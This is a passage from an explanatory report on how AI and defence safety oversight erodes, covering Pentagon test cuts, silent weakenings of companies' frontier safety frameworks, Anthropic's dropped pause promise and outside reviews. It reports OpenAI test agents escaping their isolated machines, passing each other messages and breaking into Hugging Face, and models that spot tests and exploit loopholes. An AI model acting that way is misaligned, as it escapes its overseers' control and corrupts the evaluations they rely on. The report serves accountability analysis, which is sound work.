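The armed forces can also buy some weapons through a faster route, the "middle tier of acquisition", which the law on the office's duties doesn't explicitly cover. GAO heard concerns that the armed forces might be using this route to avoid realistic testing, and only 15 of roughly 110 such efforts were on the oversight list in February 2026. Hegseth's order to drop functions not required by statute therefore put the most pressure on oversight of the fastest programs.

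Congress had told the office to report on the effects of the cuts within 60 days of a spending law, but the office hadn't done so by May 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). In an August letter on Senator Warren's website (2026), members of Congress complained that the Pentagon had taken all of the office's unclassified annual reports off its site and had given no analysis to justify the cuts. These members oppose Hegseth, but their staffing figures are GAO's. GAO described a higher risk but didn't link any weapon's failure to the cuts.

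### A faster test or no test

Six months before it reported on the cuts, GAO had shown how the Pentagon could speed up testing without doing less of it. In GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), the auditors compared the Pentagon's policies with the habits of leading companies. They recommended that the department:

- bring testers in while it is still planning how to buy a weapon
- test in repeated small rounds as the design changes, instead of once at the end
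- give testers the "digital twin", a detailed computer model of the weapon
- keep asking the people who will use it what they need

Officials on nearly half the programs that GAO asked about had not sought the testers' advice when planning the purchase. In some cases, Air Force testers waited an extra year while officials negotiated with the contractor for its data and models. Delays like these show up at the testing stage, so testers get the blame. GAO called testing the "canary in the coal mine" for programs that had started with unrealistic promises.

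A modernized test shows earlier whether a weapon works, when faults are cheaper to fix, while waiving the test leaves officials without that evidence. The difference can be unclear if officials use the maker's test results in place of a government test, so it helps to ask whether the weapon can still fail the test and whether someone outside the program will see the result.

In November 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to modernize its test facilities and, in the same memo, to reduce oversight of testing. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, adopts much of the modern approach, including shared data and earlier tests. But modern testing needs skilled people to build the computer models and check them against reality, and the office had just lost most of its experts. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, but according to the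 August letter, it had not carried out any of them.

The Army may be modernizing a security check in Project Gatekeeper, which started in October 2026. Mitchell (2026) reports in *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* that the project speeds up security approval for companies that want to sell the Army software, and that the Army plans to have advanced AI models do some of the security testing. An AI model can read far more code than a person in the same time. Planting flaws in the code, which is also a way to test human reviewers, would show whether the new process catches as much as the old one.

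### Rules made one case at a time

In his January strategy, Hegseth also gave the Pentagon 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into its contracts for AI services, which would stop suppliers from setting limits stricter than the law. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a law firm's guide for contractors, warned that the clause would conflict with the usage policies that AI companies apply to all customers.

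Within weeks, the military was in conflict with Anthropic, whose model Claude it was using. Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that attack without a human in control. In February 2026 Hegseth gave the company a deadline to drop those limits and threatened, among other things, to use the Defense Production Act. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) covers this law, which Biden had used to make companies report their safety tests.

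When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk, and the company sued. In October, 17 former officials asked the federal appeals court in Washington to reconsider its ruling in the case, saying the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", according to DefenseScoop (Vincent, 2026).

Hegseth reasonably argued that elected governments, not suppliers, should decide what the military may do. Anthropic argued that the law had not caught up with what AI makes possible. Congress could have addressed both arguments by writing rules on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. Without such rules, the outcome depended on one company's contract and a threat.

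By mid-2026 the administration had partly reversed its approach to advanced models in general. Trump signed another executive order on AI in June, and officials began vetting models case by case. AI companies asked for clear rules. In October some people also called for the industry to police itself, as Greenspan had trusted banks to do.

The government had to improvise partly because it had thrown away the general rules. Biden's order let the government see test results but not block a model, so officials who wanted to stop a dangerous release would have needed something new anyway. The computing threshold might also have aged badly. But the order had told companies when they had to report and had given officials a regular flow of information. If Trump had kept that part, the government would have had a reporting system to build on.

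Improvised rules can fit the facts better than rules from 2023, but they make it harder for a company to know in advance what it must show and for outsiders to tell whether officials treat companies equally. The FDA had the same problem with its priority vouchers when it published its criteria after choosing most of the drugs.

By December members of Congress had proposed three major sets of general AI rules, which the news site Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ on the burden of proof. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, much as the 1962 law did for drugs. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so officials who wanted to block a model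 would have less to judge it against. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. None of the three is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

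## How AI companies rewrote their safety frameworks, 2023 to 2026

While governments argued over general rules for AI, the most detailed rules about dangerous models were the ones companies wrote for themselves. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar documents within a year, and by 2025 twelve companies had one. Researchers call them frontier safety frameworks.

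In its framework, a company makes a conditional promise with three parts:

1. It names a capability that would make a model dangerous. One of Anthropic's thresholds is a model that could significantly help someone with an ordinary science degree make a chemical or biological weapon.
2. It explains how it will test whether a model has reached the threshold.
3. It commits to doing something if the model has. It might add filters that block questions about weapons, protect the model better against theft, or hold it back.

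A company can weaken its safety framework by raising the threshold, testing less often or softening the consequence. Any of these changes can let it release a model that the old framework would have stopped.

The frameworks began as voluntary documents, but two sets of rules now build on them. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework. Within thirty days of a material change, they must publish the new version with a justification. Companies that sign the code of practice under the EU's AI Act must review their framework at least every twelve months and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a changelog stating how and why the framework changed.

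California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of the company's own safety framework, though nobody yet knows what a court would count as one. The company can also rewrite the framework, and weakening a promise in it usually weakens the legal duty to keep that promise.

### What the companies had promised

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

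Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" when describing steps as serious as pausing development, and often didn't make clear who would make the final decision. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

The scores measure what companies wrote, not what they did, and a careful company might write a vague framework. Low scores are also expected in such a young industry. But a regulator or journalist can only hold a company to its wording. Stelling and colleagues also noticed that some commitments had weakened between versions, and that without changelogs outsiders could not easily tell whether a company had learned something or lowered its standards.

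### Counting the changes nobody announced

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, set out to measure this. Louis Yiven Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every public version of the twelve frameworks that could still be found. Seven companies had published at least two versions. Zhu compared twelve pairs of successive versions and coded 710 commitments in three steps:

1. Find the same commitment in the next version, and record whether the company kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. Record new commitments as additions.
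2. Decide whether the change is material, meaning that it alters the commitment's scope, trigger, actor, strength, disclosure or consequence. New wording with the same force doesn't count.
3. Read only the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post. If a reader would learn that this commitment had changed in this direction, the change is announced. If the company mentioned the subject but not the direction or substance, it is partly announced. Otherwise it is silent.

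Zhu calculated two rates of silent changes, a strict one that counts partly announced changes as silent and a lenient one that doesn't. Anthropic made 86 material changes when it revised its framework from version 2.2 to 3.0. It announced 28, partly announced 31 and did not announce 27. The strict rate is (31 + 27) / 86, or 67%, and the lenient rate is 27 / 86, or 31%.

| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Silent (strict) | Silent (lenient) |
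|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0, October 2024 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| OpenAI beta to 2, April 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0, September 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version, February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0, February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2, April 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
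| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1, April 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Naver (South Korea) 2024 to 2.0, July 2026 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions, 2025 to 2026 | 43 | 23 | 22 | no account | no account |

Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account of what had changed. Those accounts left out 64% of the material changes by a strict count and 30% by a lenient one. Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the existing commitments that changed materially were weakened, removed or moved elsewhere.

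The 75% figure excludes newly added commitments. With those included, 230 of about 480 material changes, or 48%, were weakenings. Zhu's count of weakenings also includes 54 changes that both strengthened and weakened a commitment, and without those the 75% falls to 70%. Companies loosened most of the existing commitments they changed, but they also added many new ones.

On the strict count, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient count, which covers only changes left out altogether, the figures are nearly equal, at 33% and 30%. The strict figures differ more because companies that weakened a commitment more often mentioned the subject without making clear that the promise had become weaker. Zhu thinks decoupling explains this better than structural secrecy, which would lead companies to overlook changes of both kinds, but the lenient figures make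 that less certain. Zhu doesn't claim that anyone hid anything on purpose. The people who write changelogs may be keener on the new measures.

Longer explanations did little to reduce the share of changes that companies left unmentioned. Anthropic's explanation of version 3.0 of its framework ran to about 14,000 words but, on the strict count, did not mention 67% of the changes. Google DeepMind's explanation of version 3.1 was 358 words long and left out 48%. Companies left out fewer changes when they listed more separate items, and the fewest when they published a redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit.

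Anthropic is the only company that publishes redlines, which mark the changes between versions. It has published them for five revisions, but not for its largest one. In April 2026 it described the changes in version 3.1 of its framework as two minor clarifications and some smaller edits. Zhu found five material changes, four of which weakened a commitment. The redline showed all five, but a reader who relied on Anthropic's two written summaries would have missed or misread two of them.

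Zhu recommends that the law require companies to list every material change and its direction. SB 53 requires only a justification, which a company can give in general terms without saying which promises changed. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before 2026 and 67% for the five after. There is no sign yet that the law has made companies more open, although eight revisions are too few to show much.

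Zhu wrote the coding rules and was the only human coder. Versions of Anthropic's Claude helped with the first pass and did all the independent checks, although Anthropic is one of the companies in the study. The checkers nearly always agreed with Zhu about whether a change was material. They agreed much less about whether the company had announced it, and that agreement was below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. After Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, so the 30% figure is less reliable. No one has made the same count for drug labels or bank rules, so it is unclear whether 64% is unusually high.

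### Some particular edits

A count also gives every commitment equal weight, but the edits below, all from Zhu's study, differ a lot in importance.

| Company | Before | After | What the company announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No allowance for what rivals do | It may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar ones | The new clause |
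| OpenAI, April 2025 | It would keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing | Outside testing at its own discretion | Nothing |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A threshold of AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" | "Substantially accelerating from historical rates" | That it had "sharpened" its thresholds |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | Discuss improvements to the framework every six months | At least every twelve months | That it was "adjusting" the schedule to fit regulations |
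| Meta, April 2026 | "Do not release" a high-risk model | "Deploy with mitigations" | The new wording |
| xAI, June 2026 | A dishonesty rate below one half on a test called MASK | Its own judgment of whether each risk is acceptable | Nothing |

A model that doubled the pace of AI progress would plainly have met Google DeepMind's old example. Now anyone who thinks a model has crossed the threshold must first argue about what "substantially" means. Microsoft's edit is small, but it cuts the company's promised reviews back to the legal minimum, which under the EU code is one every twelve months.

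OpenAI's clause about rivals is reasonable in one respect, because refusing to give dangerous help prevents little harm if anyone can get it from another company's model. The argument is weaker for dangers that arise inside a company, such as a model sabotaging its maker's research, because a rival's carelessness doesn't reduce them. In 2025, Google DeepMind also began to let comparisons with competitors influence its release decisions. If several companies have such clauses, one careless release can give all of them a reason to lower their safeguards, and each company that does so gives the others another reason.

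xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. In August 2025 it dropped a promise to have outsiders test its safeguards, and only a reader who compared the two documents would have known. Zhu found no explanation of the June 2026 revision either, though by then SB 53 required a justification for material changes.

Three revisions went mostly the other way. In the smallest, in December 2025, xAI strengthened three commitments, added five and weakened one. Google DeepMind's version 3.1 strengthened ten commitments, added eleven and weakened six. On the strict count, the company announced eight of the ten strengthenings and none of the six weakenings, so even its most transparent revision had the bias that Zhu describes. Meta added 57 commitments in 2026 and loosened 11, which makes its revision look like a strengthening, but the most important edit loosened the rule against releasing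 a high-risk model. Meta announced that change, and still says it won't release such a model without strong evidence that its safeguards bring the risk down.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic committed to pause training or delay releasing new models whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow its safety procedures. It began weakening this promise in October 2024, when it replaced the sentence with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Anthropic didn't mention the change in its account of the revision, but it still promised elsewhere in the policy to pause training in some circumstances.

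Anthropic also admitted in its version history (Anthropic, 2026) that in October 2024 it had finished its latest tests three days after a three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months, saying the shorter one led to rushed testing. This may be true, but NASA's managers also had technical reasons each time they relaxed a limit that the Shuttle had just broken.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 and dropped the promise to pause. Its reasons, most of which are in an announcement by Anthropic (2026), were unusually frank:

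- In the introduction to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company pointed to a collective action problem. If Anthropic paused and its rivals didn't, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.
- The thresholds had turned out to be vague. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were out before the results came in.
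- Some of the safeguards it would eventually need were beyond any single company. The research organization RAND had judged that its highest level of security, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible".
- Governments had turned toward competitiveness and were not going to require the same of everyone soon.

Anthropic said it could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the point of the policy.

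Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing protections against weapons misuse but moved stronger security against state hackers into the recommendations. It will still delay development if it has a clear lead in building a model that could dramatically speed up research, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show the risk is contained. Neither condition applies in a close race with at least one careless competitor.

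It also made two new commitments. It will publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of nonbinding goals and grade itself on them publicly. It will publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and some internal ones, with an overall judgment of the danger and its reasons for going ahead.

Anthropic's old policy required it to make a formal case that it had dealt with the risks once a model could do all the work of a junior AI researcher. On February 10 it announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it replaced the threshold with a new one, an AI that could make two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, in one year. Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, but the change removed a test that it could no longer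 be sure of passing.

### Was it better to be honest?

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, a research institute that studies how to govern AI, say in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that they first disliked the revision and then came round to it. Part of their reason is that the old promise was less firm than it looked. Since 2024, a footnote had let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund already doubted that the company would pause.

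They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and stop while others went on. It could keep the promise and use the footnote when the time came, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little to the danger. Or it could drop the promise and say so, which they prefer. The old thresholds created a similar temptation, since a company that faces heavy consequences for admitting that its model is dangerous has a reason not to admit it.

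They worried about losing a promise that was useful whether or not Anthropic kept it. Breaking it would have caused a scandal, and pausing would have convinced many people that the danger was real. A report that concludes the risk is too high and then justifies going ahead won't have the same effect. They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse. Meta and xAI did loosen commitments over the next four months, but nobody has shown that they did so because of Anthropic, and OpenAI had adopted its clause about rivals a year earlier.

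Anthropic had also said that if it used the footnote, it would put significant effort into persuading the US government to act. Under the old policy, the company might have built the same models, but it would have had to announce that it was making an exception.

Anthropic's own history is an argument against making the new goals nonbinding. When it explained version 3.0, it said the old requirements had pushed it to develop better filters for weapons questions, because it needed them to release its models. The roadmap is meant to create the same pressure without the requirement. By April, Anthropic had met two of its goals by launching some ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report. Starting projects is easier than finishing them, so this is little evidence of whether the pressure works.

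### What the reports revealed

The Risk Reports were meant to make up for the lost promise. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed part of the first one and did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion that there was very little risk of its models automating research and causing a catastrophe (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence that had come out since.

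Anthropic's second report, published in August, was 186 pages long. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary on ai.rud.is, the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in its weapons filters, which were among the protections it had promised to maintain whatever its rivals did. The old policy could not have prevented such an oversight, and without the report outsiders might never have heard of it.

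The report was less informative about the speed of AI research. Anthropic told the public that AI was making its progress significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its threshold was two years of progress in one year, which is a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was accurate but left out how close Anthropic was to the threshold.

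In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, the reviewers agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In a separate study of internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the range at roughly 1.3 to 3 times and quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought Anthropic had already passed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

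Five days later Anthropic said that it had. In an amended filing for its stock market launch, it said it had based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed current models do. Its policy applies in either case, so it could have waited for firmer evidence and chose not to.

Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to better security research, closer monitoring of its own AI development, tests of how its models behave, and Risk Reports with at least one outside reviewer. Williams and Freund note that the company had used much the same definition, two years of progress in one, for the higher of its two old thresholds. Under the old rules, Anthropic would have needed security strong enough to stop state hackers from stealing the model, or else would have had to pause or invoke the footnote. So the February revision made a practical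 difference within nine months.

### How far outsiders can check

The terms of METR's reviews varied. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any of it, but redacted nothing. METR got far more access for its study of research speed, including interviews with staff. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying the details could speed up other AI developers.

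This reason is hard to dismiss, since publishing a recipe for faster AI research would make the race worse. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets, and outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material is sensitive for each reason. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and say what kind of evidence was missing, which is more than most companies allow, but readers still have to take the most important part on trust.

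On November 18, the day before Anthropic went public, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, organized *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers accuse the company of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026) reported in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the signers included Nobel and Turing prize winners as well as a founder known online as Beff Jezos, who campaigns for faster AI development. By November 24 the statement had more than 1,000 signatures, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*, the Center's newsletter.

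The word "quietly" is unfair to the February revision as a whole, because Anthropic explained at length why it dropped the pause. It does fit the 2024 edit to the original promise and the 27 changes that Anthropic left out of its explanation in 2026. One of those changes ended a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic also had the highest score in the study by Stelling and colleagues, who scored its framework before version 3.0, and it is the only company that publishes redlines. A company that publishes more gives its critics more to find, and xAI's four unexplained revisions attracted no statement like this one. Still, Anthropic sells itself on safety, so it is reasonable to hold it to a higher standard than companies that don't.

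### The pause and the four questions

Anthropic could state the exact purpose of its promised pause, which was to stop it from building models it couldn't make safe. It never called the promise red tape or said the danger had passed. It argued that a promise by one company would not reduce the danger and might increase it. That argument is a forecast, because Anthropic itself says the situation in which it pauses while others race ahead "has not yet arisen".

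Anthropic replaced the pause, which would have kept a dangerous model from existing, with Risk Reports, which describe the danger after the company has decided to accept it. The reports have found real problems, and they cover internal models better than anything Anthropic published before. But they only provide information, so they are not a good substitute for a pause.

The burden of proof also changed. Anthropic used to describe its policy as a commitment not to train or release dangerous models unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Now a strong argument for safety is required only if the company is clearly in the lead or its rivals are all being careful. Otherwise, its chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide whether the risk is justified. If they rely on the argument that rivals would cause the harm anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a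 body meant to represent the public interest, must also approve.

Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it went public, at a value of $1.5 trillion. Its shareholders can lose only the value of their shares. Its policy covers harms that include a weapon far more damaging than COVID-19, and nearly all of the loss from such a weapon would fall on people who own no shares and had no say in revising the policy. Since April 2026 the Trust has had the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report. Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not used this power when the August report came out.

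## Signs that a safety policy is eroding inside an AI company

A company can drift away from its safety policy without editing it, so comparing versions of the document won't reveal all of the drift. Nobody rewrote NASA's rules before Challenger, yet Thiokol's engineers had to prove that the launch was unsafe. The earlier cases suggest nine signs to look for inside an AI company. A careful company could show any of them too, so the table pairs each sign with an innocent explanation.

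| Sign | How to measure it | Earlier case | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff must prove danger before anything stops | In a sample of disputes, count how often work went on while the question was open | The night before Challenger's launch | Most alarms are false, and stopping for all of them teaches people to ignore them |
| Time for testing shrinks | Days between testers getting the final version and its release | The FDA's one-to-two-month voucher reviews | Testers started earlier or automated their work |
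| The safety team loses people, computing power, its reporting line or the power to block | Its share of staff and computing, whom its head answers to, how many launches it has delayed | The Pentagon's testing office | The company moved its specialists into product teams |
| Managers measure speed but not safety | Count the measures of each in executives' reports and bonus plans | The Pentagon's monthly reports on its AI projects | Speed is easier to measure |
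| Waivers become routine | Share of requests granted, and repeat waivers of the same rule | Six waivers for the Shuttle's booster joint | The rule is badly drafted |
| Known problems stay open longer | Age of the open findings, especially the serious ones | Silicon Valley Bank's 31 open findings | Reviewers are finding harder problems |
| "Must" becomes "may" and numbers vanish | Compare versions line by line | The 2018 law that let the Fed decide what to require of mid-sized banks | The old number was arbitrary |
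| Safety staff leave and say why | Departure rate against other teams, and the reasons people give | The advisers who resigned over Aduhelm | Rivals pay more |
| Managers talk about safety work as friction | How plans and meeting notes describe it, and whether they mention what it prevents | The Pentagon's "blockers" | Some of it really is red tape |

### A warning that didn't travel

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking problems escaped their isolated computers and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the dates. The agents had been leaving each other messages in a shared software store since May 12, and by May 26 one of them had reached the internet. An internal team noticed both in late May. On July 4 heavy traffic from the agents crashed the store, and the next day OpenAI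 opened a security incident. The leaders handling the incident didn't know about the messages, and they closed the weaknesses they could see, had the store rebuilt and let the tests restart. The agents were back online by July 8 and inside Hugging Face by July 11. OpenAI realized on July 20 that its own agents were responsible.

So a problem known to some staff stayed open for more than seven weeks without reaching the people who could have acted on it. This is structural secrecy, much as when Thiokol's analysis of the burned rings reached NASA headquarters as a single chart. *Deviant Machines* (2026), which applies research on industrial accidents to the AI incidents of that summer, treats the weeks before the crash as an "incubation period". That is the sociologist Barry Turner's term for a stretch when warnings pile up and nobody recognizes them.

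Warnings are easier to spot afterwards, as OpenAI pointed out when it admitted that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Staff at a large AI company presumably see agents do strange things every day, and an agent leaving a note may not have looked urgent. Judging whether OpenAI was generally slow to follow up would require a list of every anomaly staff reported that spring and the date someone dealt with it.

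OpenAI has since shifted the burden of proof when a safety alarm goes off. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), an automated monitor now pages the safety, security and research teams when a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary. If the teams can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On the Challenger teleconference, by contrast, engineers had to show that launching was unsafe. The new rule will be hardest to follow after a run of false alarms, so the useful figures are the number of alarms, the share that led to a pause, and whether that share falls over time.

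Decisions about safeguards for a whole model work differently. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, urges OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the group. It also says it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives. Somebody has to make the final decision, and a chief executive is at least easy to hold responsible. But it matters a great deal whether leaders reject the group's advice often or never, and outsiders don't know which is closer to the truth.

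### Less time to test

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models for dangerous abilities, compared with months in the past. GPT-4, released in 2023, had six months of testing, and one person who took part told the newspaper that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. The Washington Post had reported in 2024 that OpenAI squeezed the safety tests for GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners on GPT-4o, and in 2025 it said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

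Automation may not make up for the time lost when a company shortens its testing. Suppose that testers need two months on average to find a particular dangerous ability, and that they are as likely to find it on one day as on any other. They then have a 95% chance of finding it in six months and an 11% chance in one week. If automation lets them do ten times as much each day, their chance in one week rises to 69%, so they would still be far more likely to miss the ability than with six months of ordinary testing. Some abilities may also turn up only after someone has had time to think of a new kind of test, and running more of the old tests wouldn't help find those.

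A day of testing may also be less useful than before. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped prepare, concludes that reliable testing before release has become harder. Models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

Outsiders can rarely measure testing time, because a company may test early versions for months and the final one for days. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), which reports test results for OpenAI's Astra model, is dated September 3, 2026, 27 days after the company first publicly warned about what Astra could do. The card includes evaluations by two outside groups, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. Every system card could easily give the date on which testers received the released version.

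### Closed teams and a fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI closed the team. People who knew the team told Fortune magazine that it had never received that share. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI closed its team on readiness for highly capable AI in October 2024 and its mission alignment team in February 2026, and described the 2026 change as a routine reorganization.

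OpenAI closed three safety teams in 21 months, but that is weak evidence that it does less safety work. It moved many of the staff to other teams, where they may have done the same work with more influence over products. In December 2025 it was also advertising for a new head of preparedness, the group that tests for dangerous abilities. However, OpenAI's promise about the Superalignment team included a number, so outsiders could ask whether the company had kept it. No such number exists for safety staff who have moved into product teams.

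In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses computing equal to about 20% of the computing it monitors. This is a real use of resources, but it differs from the earlier 20%. The new figure applies only to the computing OpenAI uses to run models under the monitor, and the resources go to watching today's models rather than to research on how to control later ones.

A safety team can also lose capacity without losing staff. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its models cannot secretly work against their makers, and describes one way such an argument could fail. Teams start by using AI for low-risk jobs such as code review, then give it more to do, while people check less and understand less. The outside reviewers did not find that this had happened at Google. A simple test at any company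 would be to ask safety staff to explain a recent decision without help from the AI that recommended it.

### Leaving and speaking up

Leike was one of several people who left OpenAI's safety work in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned that April because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly, and William Saunders, another former researcher, testified to the Senate in September. Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies are drifting as NASA did. They say several of these accounts describe standards slipping because nothing had visibly gone wrong, and they suggest reading the accounts together and checking them against the dates of policy changes and rivals' launches.

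The reasons people give for resigning are often too general to show whether a safety policy is eroding. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and wrote in a resignation letter about "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", but gave no example that an outsider could check. Two weeks later Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but nobody can tell from the letter whether the two were connected. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same month over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT, a serious but different complaint.

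People who leave are also a biased sample, because those who are content stay and say nothing, and some of the unhappy ones can't talk. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had made departing staff choose between signing a lifelong promise not to criticize it and risking the shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the terms. The next month 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter in which they asked companies to let staff warn the public about risks. In February 2026 hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging their leaders to hold to the limits on military use that Anthropic was defending against the Pentagon.

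Complaint letters from staff are hard to interpret, because a company where people can sign them may be healthier than one where nobody dares to. An auditor would worry more if complaints suddenly stopped than if a few kept coming.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected employees who assess or manage catastrophic risks, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report concerns. An engineer on another team who finds the same danger gets weaker protection. Company policies vary too. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks and found the strongest commitments to letting staff speak up at Anthropic and G42, an Abu Dhabi company. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or lower on building a culture that takes risk seriously. The chipmaker Nvidia scored highest, at 75%, and its framework provides for safety drills and interviews with engineers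 about early warning signs.

A company may have a good written policy but bad practices. The Future of Life Institute gave Meta's whistleblowing policy a reasonably good score while the company was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

### Exceptions, measures and words

AI companies don't publish lists of their waivers. One skipped step became public in June 2024, when Kokotajlo told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India without the approval of a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it.

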